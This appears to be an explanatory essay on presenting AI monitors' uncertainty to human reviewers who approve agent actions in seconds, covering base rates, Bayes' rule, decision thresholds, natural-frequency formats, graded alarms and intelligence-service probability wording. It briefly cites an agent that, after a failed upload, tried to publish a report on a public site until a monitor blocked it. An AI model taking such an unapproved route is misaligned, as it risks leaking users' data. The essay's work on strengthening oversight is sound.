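# Communicating machine uncertainty to human reviewers who have seconds to decide

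## The decision a reviewer faces

Human review is a common safeguard on AI systems, in which a person, the reviewer, approves, stops or checks what a system proposes before it takes effect. Developers rely on it heavily for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that run commands, move files and send messages on somebody's behalf. Because an agent may propose hundreds of actions in a day, some products add a monitor, a second program that examines each proposed action and flags the ones that look harmful. The reviewer then depends on what the screen shows about a machine's judgement, which may be wrong. Showing reviewers how uncertain that judgement is remains an open problem. *CURE2026* (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026), the outline of a research workshop on the question, reports no consensus on guidelines. It describes agents as a harder case still, because users cannot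 directly see how multiple agents interact.

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an ordinary example of this decision. An agent tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it set out to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A monitor blocked the step, and the user got a prompt to choose what to do next. Suppose the user has only a few seconds. They can allow the publication, stop it, or look further, perhaps by opening the report to see what is in it.

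### What the reviewer needs to know

To choose well, the reviewer needs to know the likelihood of harm. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, as in "there is a 70% chance that this report contains confidential data". This probability should account for the base rate, which is how common the event is across all cases. If one upload in 500 leaks something, the base rate is 0.2%, which is low enough that most flags can be false alarms even when the monitor is good.

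A monitor can arrive at 70% by scanning the whole file or by guessing from its name. Analytic confidence is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood are. People usually rate it high, moderate or low, as in "70%, but with low confidence, because the monitor saw only the file name". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) makes much the same distinction between direct uncertainty, about the fact itself, and indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty is direct uncertainty, and doubt about the forensic expert's competence is indirect.

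Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids US intelligence analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior officials who found such sentences confusing. The National Intelligence University (2024) reviewed the practice and reported that the rule had not ended the confusion, even though these officials presumably had more time than reviewers who must decide in seconds.

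An AI system may also state how confident it is in its output, in words or numbers, for example "I am 95% sure that the report is safe to publish". This stated confidence comes from the same system that may have made a mistake in the output, and it may not match the true likelihood that the output is correct or the strength of the evidence.

Analysts who work under the ODNI standards must also set out plausible alternative explanations, which could help the reviewer at the prompt too. For example, the public site may be the project's official home, where the team always intended to release the report. The reviewer also has to weigh the consequences of each mistake. Nobody can recall a leaked report, whereas a needless stop wastes a little time, so even a fairly small chance of harm justifies stopping. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission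 decisions, recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, so that reviewers stop treating all actions of one type as equally risky.

All of this takes time to read. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* reports that adults in its experiment read short texts silently at 252 words a minute, or just over four words a second. This 24-word warning covers the likelihood, the evidence, an alternative, and the consequences of publishing and stopping: "Probably a leak. The only evidence is the file name. The site may be an official mirror. Publication is irreversible; stopping loses an hour." At that speed, a reader with five seconds would get only as far as the word "stopping" and have no time to think about the decision.

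People who set their own pace take well over a few seconds to decide, even when they see only a short description of the action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions with no time limit, each using one of four screens. The median decision took 16 seconds on a bare prompt with a short description of the action, and 33 to 39 seconds on the two screens that added the user's original instructions and the history of the agent's steps.

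Shorter prompts do not solve the problem by themselves. Most approval prompts in commercial products are a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example `python3 setup.py`. The command takes about a second to read and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

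Reviewers can make two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, such as allowing the public upload when the report holds customer data. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, such as blocking an upload that the user had asked for. One error can decrease without the other. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's correct recommendations but not to reject more of its incorrect ones. When a monitor checks the agent, the reviewer has two AI outputs to rely on and can make both errors in one decision. A reviewer who overrides a correct flag and lets the leak happen has relied too much on the agent and too little on the monitor.

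Both terms classify a decision by its outcome, which is convenient for researchers but slightly unfair to reviewers. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast made rain likely enough. That person has decided well even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a reviewer who allows a minor, reversible action with a 2% chance of harm may have chosen correctly and still be counted as overrelying if the harm occurs.

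### Two sets of ten forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. If a monitor marks many actions as 60% likely to be harmful, about 60% of them should turn out harmful. Discrimination is how well confidence, or a reviewer's own ratings, separates right outputs from wrong ones. A monitor discriminates well if harmful actions get clearly higher figures than harmless ones. A system can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe the extreme case of a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

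Take ten proposed actions, six of them harmful, and two monitors that each show a probability of harm.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monitor | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Graded monitor | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Harmful? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

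Both monitors are perfectly calibrated on these ten actions. The flat monitor scores all ten at 60%, and six are harmful. The graded monitor scores five at 80%, of which four are harmful, and five at 40%, of which two are harmful. If the reviewer has time to open only five actions, the flat monitor's identical scores don't help in choosing them, and five random picks will find three harmful actions on average. With the graded monitor, the reviewer opens the five scored at 80% and finds four.

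The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher figure than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. A perfect monitor scores 1.0. The flat monitor scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the graded one scores 17/24, or about 0.71.

That is within the range for real language models. Yona and colleagues collected published results on how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The models include GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer ones may do better. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce its error rate to 5% would also remove 52% of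 its correct answers.

A monitor that discriminates well but is poorly calibrated causes a different problem. If the graded monitor reported 99% and 90% instead of 80% and 40%, the order of the actions and the AUROC would stay the same, but a reviewer who believed the numbers would see ten near-certain disasters when there are six.

Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise discrimination or calibration. Yona and colleagues want evaluations of language models to favour discrimination. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues for calibration as a primary target. Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because the paper broadens "calibration" to cover any systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, including using a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason about 2 + 3. Discrimination helps a reviewer choose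 which case to open, and calibration matters once the reviewer weighs the number itself against the consequences of stopping and allowing.

### How the message can fail

Suppose the reviewer allows the upload and the report leaks. The monitor may have shown 5% when the right estimate was 60%. Or it may have shown 60%, but the reviewer thought that meant the risk was slight. Or the reviewer may have understood that the risk was 60% and allowed the upload anyway. The leak looks the same in all three cases, but a wrong estimate calls for a better model, a misreading calls for better wording, and a poor decision may call for training, a plainer statement of the consequences, or more time.

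Researchers can check for wrong estimates without a human reader by comparing a system's probabilities with what turned out to be true, as they do when scoring forecasts and testing language models. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial language models while varying the role each model played, such as an employee trying to impress the boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between roles. Those models are old by now, but the result is a reason for caution about applying a benchmark's calibration figure to an approval prompt, where the context is different again.

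Measuring misreading requires other methods, chiefly studies that ask people what probability they took from a word, a number or a passage of text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) extracted the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o in each answer. They then showed people the answer with the model's explanation and no number, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was useful for identifying errors, but the default explanations did not convey it.

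Readers also infer confidence from unintended cues. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that prior beliefs about a system and the speed of its decisions both affect how confident people think it is. This is a problem for agents, which are usually fast. Telling people the system's overall accuracy seems to help.

A person can also read a probability correctly and still choose badly. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of deciding whether to salt a car park that may freeze overnight. Leaving it unsalted on a freezing night loses 100 points, and salting it on a mild night loses 10. At a 16% chance of frost, leaving it unsalted loses 16 points on average and salting it loses about 8. Somebody who reads "16%" and leaves the car park unsalted because it probably won't freeze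 has made the worse choice.

Only a study that asks people to make a decision can detect this, and even then the cause of an error is hard to identify. According to Hullman and colleagues, a person may start from the wrong base rate, fail to extract the information in the display, combine the two incorrectly, or choose the wrong action for the belief they end up with. Researchers can call any of these a human failing only if the experiment gave participants enough information for an ideal reasoner to find the best choice. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's choices, only 10 provided enough information.

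Their illustration is a made-up study in which people use a delay predictor to decide whether to book flights. Participants see the prediction and a confidence score, but they never learn how often flights run late or exactly what the score measures. If participants follow wrong predictions, the researchers cannot tell whether they relied too much on the predictor or made a reasonable guess.

Most studies test only one of these failures. Tests of language models usually measure only the model's estimate, while studies of probability words usually measure only the reader's. Wu and colleagues cite surveys of research on uncertainty displays, which found that most studies measured how accurately people perceived the display or asked how satisfied or confident they felt. Few gave people a well-defined decision to make.

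Records of real approvals and case reports from military targeting show what people did, but seldom what they understood. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. By itself, that figure could mean that users correctly judge nearly every prompt to be harmless, or that they have stopped reading the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the similar point that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

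Hossain and colleagues are a rare exception because they measured comprehension, decisions and the calibration of reviewers' own confidence separately, and also tested the monitor on its own. The monitor caught 89% of 120 violations. On the bare prompt, reviewers answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly and approved 55% of the harmful requests. On the clearest screen, which summarised the combined effect of the agent's steps, comprehension rose to 82% and harmful approvals fell to 24%. Reviewers made better decisions on the screens they understood better, across all four screens. These figures are imprecise because each screen had only 20 volunteers. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, whereas Anthropic thinks that most real prompts concern safe, routine commands.

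## Base rates and the costs of error

The same monitor's flags are less likely to be correct in ordinary work, where hardly any requests are harmful, than in an experiment where half are. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
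|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

A flagged action has an 8% chance of being harmful. If a developer labels each flag "90%" because the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, a reviewer with a few seconds will probably take that number as the chance that this action is harmful. A "99% accurate" label would also be true but no more useful. The monitor classifies 9,899 of the 10,000 actions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would get 9,990 right.

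Trained people make the same mistake with more time to think. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) recounts a problem that the researcher David Eddy put to physicians. About 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for just under 10% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Of 100 physicians, 95 estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%.

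### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds, which here means the number of harmful actions for each harmless one:

odds of harm after a flag = odds before the flag × (share of harmful actions flagged ÷ share of harmless actions flagged)

The odds before the flag are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The fraction in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds after the flag are therefore 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8%.

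So the flag is strong evidence, since it makes harm 90 times more likely in terms of odds. The probability stays low because it started so low. With the same monitor and other base rates, the result changes enormously:

| Harmful actions | Chance that a flagged action is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

When a monitor is tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless actions, 99% of its flags may be correct. Showing that figure on a prompt in ordinary work would mislead reviewers, because harmful actions are much rarer there and a smaller share of flags will be correct.

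Catching more of the harmful actions hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. If the monitor caught all 10, it would be right in 10 flags out of 110, or 9%. If it caught 9 but its false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, it would be right in 9 flags out of 19, or 47%.

### The decision threshold

Whether 8% is enough to stop an action depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the likelihood of harm, C_stop the cost of stopping a harmless action, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action then costs p × C_miss on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is cheaper when

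p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_stop

which rearranges to

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which stopping an action costs less, on average, than letting it through.

Suppose that a needless stop wastes three minutes. If a missed harm takes two and a half hours to repair, 50 times as long, the threshold for stopping is 1/51, or about 2%, so the reviewer should stop a flagged action with an 8% probability of harm. If the repair takes only a quarter of an hour, five times as long as the stop, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the reviewer should let through an action with the same flag and probability.

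Reviewers who allow an action because it is "probably fine" are in effect using a threshold of 50%, which is right only when wrongly allowing an action is as bad as wrongly stopping one. They can do better without knowing exactly how bad each error is. The 109 flags contain about 11 false alarms for each true one, so stopping them all is worthwhile if one missed harm is worse than about 11 needless stops. Most people could make that comparison for a leaked customer database without putting a price on the leak.

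### When a check is worth the time

Reviewers can often do something other than allow or stop, such as opening the file. Doctors have a similar option when they can order a test before deciding on treatment. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests only in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

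The main cost of a check is the reviewer's time. Suppose a full check takes 36 seconds, which is a cost of 0.2, and always reveals whether the action is harmful. This cost is the same whatever the probability of harm, p. Checking therefore has a lower expected cost than allowing the action when p is above 0.2 / C_miss, and a lower expected cost than stopping it when p is below 80%. If a missed harm has a cost of 50, the reviewer should check any action with p between 0.4% and 80%. If the cost is 5, the range is 4% to 80%. The reviewer should check an action flagged at 8% in either case.

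Now suppose the reviewer has only nine seconds. This hurried check costs 0.05, but it misses 30% of harmful actions and leads the reviewer to stop 10% of harmless ones. These are the total costs for all 109 flags:

| Response to every flag | If a missed harm costs 50 | If a missed harm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 450 | 45 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 |
| Full check, then decide | 22 | 22 |
| Hurried check, then decide | 150 | 29 |

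A hurried check is reasonable when the potential harms are minor. When they are severe, it is worse than stopping every action without review, because the harms it misses outweigh the needless stops it avoids. A reviewer who can't check a dangerous action properly should stop it, or hold it until somebody can.

These costs are invented, and the assumption of a perfect check is generous. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about as long on the fuller screens and still approved some harmful requests. Fully checking 109 flags would also take more than an hour in total and find nine harmful actions.

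### Can people use counts?

Reviewers have no time to do this arithmetic at the prompt, so the way the screen presents the numbers matters a lot. The best-studied aid is the natural frequency, a probability stated as counts of cases, such as "9 of 109 flagged actions".

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems like the one about breast cancer. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions, some using percentages and others using natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right, allowing for rounding, and the written working showed a valid method.

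Answers were correct 16% of the time when the problem gave the usual three percentages (the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate), and 46% of the time when it gave the same information in natural frequencies. A shorter version gave only the number of positive tests and the number of those that were true. With that version 50% of answers were correct, compared with 28% for the equivalent percentages. It is odd that half the answers were still wrong when the text had supplied both numbers in "8 of 103".

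Professionals seem to benefit too. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) tested physicians on four diagnostic problems, 46% of answers were correct when the information was given as frequencies, and the format helped on all four problems. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) note in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that studies have also found a benefit in law and education.

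Later research found a smaller benefit. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, conducted a meta-analysis to reconcile twenty years of studies. Average success was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three in four people still got the wrong answer with the better format.

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of the people who failed had converted the counts back into percentages and then got lost in the harder calculation. The researchers suspect that schooling is the cause, because German textbooks teach probability mostly through percentages and students may not regard counts as proper mathematics. Another possible explanation is that people balk at even simple sums. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian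 problem solving* cites evidence that performance drops sharply when a problem needs more than one arithmetic step.

The benefit also varies between people. In Chapman and Liu's study of 342 college students, it went mainly to those who were already good with numbers. Pighin and colleagues tried to replicate the one study that had reported a substantial benefit for patients. They attributed the original result to how the researchers had scored the answers, and argued that natural frequencies could even hinder informed decisions. McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer replied that this critique itself relied on a single task and a crude scoring criterion. The dispute is mostly about how much ordinary patients gain, while the average advantage in calculating a predictive value has held up across many studies.

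Some of the disagreement comes from calling any count a natural frequency. Gigerenzer (2011) traced a contradiction between two publications to differing definitions, and defined a natural frequency as a joint count of two events, such as patients who have the disease and also test positive. On an approval prompt, "The monitor catches 9 of 10 harmful actions" is a count, but it gives the hit rate. A reviewer can mistake that for the chance that a flagged action is harmful, just as with "90%". "9 of 109 flagged actions were harmful" gives the proportion among flagged actions, the group the reviewer is looking at.

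Researchers also disagree about why the format works. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to learn from counts of events, and that percentages are a recent invention. Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account think counts help because they make it obvious which group sits inside which, so anything else that does this should help too. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review good evidence for the second view in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, although they think neither account is complete. Adding a diagram raised average success from 4% to 26% with percentages, and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. In one study, advanced medical students who had diagrams with the numbers already filled in solved at least 70% of problems in either format. A row of 109 squares with 9 coloured in might therefore help a reviewer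 more than the sentence alone, though none of these studies tested that on an approval prompt.

Training can help too. Fenwick and colleagues describe a one-hour class in which medical students learned to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. Two months later, 47% solved the test problems, compared with 16% of students who had learned the formula.

All of this evidence does not transfer neatly to a reviewer with five seconds. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students spent three and a half to five minutes on each problem, doing a calculation that software can do for the reviewer. The low success rates are mainly a reason not to make people combine the separate figures themselves.

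### Showing the result instead of the ingredients

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested this in ten-second trials. Sixty participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a screen while also reporting whether a person appeared in any of four drone photographs. An imperfect detector sounded an alert when it detected a person. Participants could trust the detector or switch screens to check the photographs themselves, which took time from the joystick task.

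Each participant saw one of three descriptions of the detector. Some saw its hit rate and the equivalent rate for empty photographs. Others saw its predictive values, meaning how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it stayed silent. The rest saw only how often it was right overall.

The less reliable of the detector's two versions was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent. Participants who saw the predictive values left a silent detector unchecked in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who saw the overall rate and 38% for those who saw the hit rate. Across both versions, the hit-rate group had the lowest combined score on the two tasks.

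The benefit came from the joystick task, where participants who made fewer needless checks had more time. The three groups were about equally good at detecting people and did not differ significantly in how readily they obeyed an alert. Du and colleagues also found that the overall rate worked about as well as the predictive values for the combined score. That may not hold for rare harms. A person appeared in 30% of their trials, whereas for the monitor with 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the overall rate is 99% and is almost no help in judging whether a flag is correct.

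### False alarms and ignored warnings

People also learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. Many match their response rate to the share of alarms that prove true, which is called probability matching. Others respond to nearly every alarm or to almost none. In an experiment reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), only 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were true, compared with 90% of participants when 90% of alarms were true. Considerably more participants ignored nearly all alarms once fewer than 40% were true.

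A monitor whose flags are right 8% of the time is far below that level, and habituation to approval requests may worsen the problem. But ignoring its flags is a mistake only if the harms are serious enough. If a missed harm is assigned a cost of 5, a reviewer who can't check is right to allow all 109.

When flags all look alike, the best response is the same for each, so probability matching is wrong at either cost of a missed harm. Suppose a reviewer stops 9 of the 109 flags at random to match the 8% base rate. If a missed harm costs 50, the total cost is about 420, compared with 100 for stopping everything. If it costs 5, the total is about 50, compared with 45 for allowing everything.

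One remedy is to make high-risk and low-risk flags look different. Suppose the monitor divides its 109 flags into 16 red ones, of which 7 are harmful, and 93 amber ones, of which 2 are harmful. A red flag then has a 44% chance of being harmful, and an amber flag about 2%. If a missed harm counts as 5 and stopping a harmless action counts as 1, the reviewer can stop the red ones and allow the amber ones for a total loss of 19, less than half the loss from allowing everything.

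Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms of this kind in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can improve how people divide their attention and do not necessarily add to their load. But the experiment had only four participants.

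Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test with 60 people, and Du and colleagues cite its results in support of their own. Participants ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system inspected a container every eight seconds. Half had an ordinary system with a single red alarm. The other half had one that issued the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms, 88% of which were true, and less certain amber warnings.

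Among participants who could not check alerts, users of the ordinary system acted on about two-thirds of alarms. Users of the graded system acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. Other participants could open a picture of the container that showed whether an alert was correct. In this group, users of the ordinary system checked 92% of alarms, while users of the graded system checked 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms. Both sets of users made equally few errors, but those with the graded system completed more orders because they spent less time checking.

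A later experiment from Manzey's laboratory, in which the 59 participants had no way to check the alarms, was less favourable to multi-level warnings. A green, amber and red system did not significantly outperform an ordinary alarm. A four-level system did, but most of its users ignored the lowest warnings, and about half treated the higher warnings like full alarms. The best results came from an ordinary alarm with a stricter cut-off, which stayed silent in doubtful cases. The alarm alone missed more faults, but users followed it so consistently that together they missed fewer.

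Concluding that monitors should flag less would be risky. Participants lost two points for every wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or let a faulty one through, so repairing was the better choice only when the chance of a fault was above 50%. The strict alarm happened to separate cases at about that threshold. It stayed silent on a group of containers, 18% of which were faulty. If a missed fault had lost participants 50 times as many points as a needless repair, they should have repaired all of them.

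Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings on a simulated sonar screen showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise. The display's position and form may partly explain this. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson studied identification aids for soldiers and found that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the likelihood appeared in the same display as the aid's verdict rather than separately.

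Faults and targets were also common in these laboratory experiments, often 30% of cases, because an experiment with rare events would take very long to run. The exact response rates are unlikely to hold for a reviewer who sees one harmful action in a thousand.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The calculation for the 109 flags assumed that 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful. For new AI behaviour, often nobody knows that rate, and it can change with each new model, task or attacker, so a precise "8%" based on last month's agent could be badly wrong today.

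A running tally avoids part of the problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician without books or statistics who has seen 103 patients with a certain symptom, 8 of whom had the disease. She can estimate the next patient's risk as 8 in 103 without knowing how common the disease is in the population, because her counts already reflect it. A monitor's developer can likewise record how many past flags proved right and show reviewers "9 of the last 109 flags like this were harmful".

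Unlike percentages, counts also show how much evidence there is. "9 of 109" and "1 of 12" both come to about 8%, but by a standard 95% interval, the first is compatible with a true rate between 4% and 15%, and the second with anything from 1% to 35%. The thresholds of 2% and 17% both fall outside the first range but inside the second, so only the larger record settles either decision. Even if none of the first 50 flags for a new kind of action proved harmful, the true rate could be nearly 6%, which is high enough to justify stopping when a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a needless stop.

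To tally how often flags are right, somebody has to check them. When a reviewer stops an action, nobody sees whether it would have done harm, so a team has to investigate at least a sample of stopped actions. Reviewers' approvals are a poor substitute, because if people approve out of habit, the tally will count harmful actions as harmless. The next reviewer will then see a reassuring number that reflects earlier reviewers' inattention. The tally should also restart, or at least carry a warning, when the agent changes.

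A team without a tally can work out how common harm would have to be for stopping to make sense. With this monitor, if a missed harm costs 50, stopping a flagged action is worthwhile when more than about 1 action in 4,500 is harmful. If a missed harm costs 5, the threshold is about 1 in 450. A team that can only place the base rate between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000 knows enough to stop the flagged action if a missed harm costs 50, because the whole range is above the threshold. If a missed harm costs 5, the threshold falls inside the range, so the team doesn't know enough to stop the action and a check is more attractive.

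This method still relies on the monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate, which can also change. The false alarm rate is fairly easy to track because harmless actions are plentiful. The hit rate is harder to track because developers measure it on harms they already know about, and the monitor may miss a new kind of harm entirely. If the number of flags doubles, the team can't tell from the count alone whether the agent has become more dangerous or the monitor less accurate.

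For a kind of action with no track record, any percentage on the prompt would be mostly guesswork. The screen can still show the reviewer how much harm a mistake would do. A message such as "New kind of action, no record yet. Deletes the only copy." gives the reviewer enough reason to stop.

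## How intelligence services express doubt

Intelligence analysts regularly have to warn about events with no track record, such as the first invasion of its kind. Since the 1950s, intelligence services have tried fixed phrases, percentages, letter grades and confidence levels, and have left candid records of how colleagues and readers reacted. This evidence shows only what experienced professionals settled on for readers with minutes or hours to spare, and a service can keep a rule for decades without learning whether it improves readers' decisions.

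### A "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how one phrase misled both its readers and its writers. In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his staff had assumed a much lower chance.

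Kent then asked the other members of the board how likely they had thought an invasion was when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. He found this disagreement more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon gave up, because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them anyway. The second attempt started from the numbers and had only five levels:

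| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Sherman Kent and his CIA colleagues reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate, and they banned modifying it with words such as "serious" and "distinct". Kent hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, unless analysts had already dulled them by mentioning too many trivial possibilities. On an approval prompt, "no record yet" also tells reviewers that the odds are unknown, and overusing it for trivial risks can likewise lead them to ignore it.

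A footnote in Kent's essay describes a problem with the lower half of the scale. A 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound negligible. This is a serious problem for reviewers because, when the decision threshold is as low as 2%, "probably not harmful" would describe many actions they ought to stop.

Some admirers pinned the scale to their office walls and wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Many others laughed at it or never looked at it. Kent called his more thoughtful opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets believed that writing about uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that if many readers are poets too, those readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer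 chooses the phrase. Kent conceded the point and deplored it. Researchers have since tested the poets' argument by asking people what they take the official phrases to mean.

Foster soon left, and Kent stopped pressing for an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time. Synonyms such as "we believe" and "we doubt" kept appearing, partly because nobody would tell the head of the CIA that his handwritten revision broke the rules. Combining terms also caused trouble, because if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean 56%, but the writer almost always just wanted to sound modest.

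Other specialists had their own scales. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for what Kent would have called "probable". A reviewer today could easily see two different words used for the same likelihood if the agent and the monitor come from different companies.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

By the early 1970s, White House and Pentagon officials were complaining that intelligence reports left out how doubtful their conclusions were. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, responded. The title comes from General Samuel Wilson, who became the DIA's director in 1976 and thought analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could.

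In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing two measures of uncertainty in selected reports. A percentage gave the probability that a judgement was valid, and a letter from A to C gave the analyst's confidence in the source material, so a reader might see "70%" and "B" in the same report. A monitor could similarly show a likelihood of harm and a grade for its evidence.

When the trial ended, the DIA surveyed 750 readers of its current-intelligence notices, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and felt they increased their confidence in the information and made briefings more credible. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. They also thought expressions of uncertainty were more useful in current reporting than in longer-range estimates. In July the agency extended percentages to all major judgements in the notices and dropped the letters.

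The survey is weak evidence for percentages. Five in six readers did not reply, and those who liked the new format may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured approval rather than understanding. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the percentages are accurate, which the DIA did not consistently check. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices, recalled that percentages "did not always work well" and blamed poor training and the failure to track accuracy.

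The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably a couple of years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but thinks its sponsors' departure was one of the main causes. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defence secretary whose complaints had prompted the trial, left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that analysts could quantify uncertainty or that doing so would be useful.

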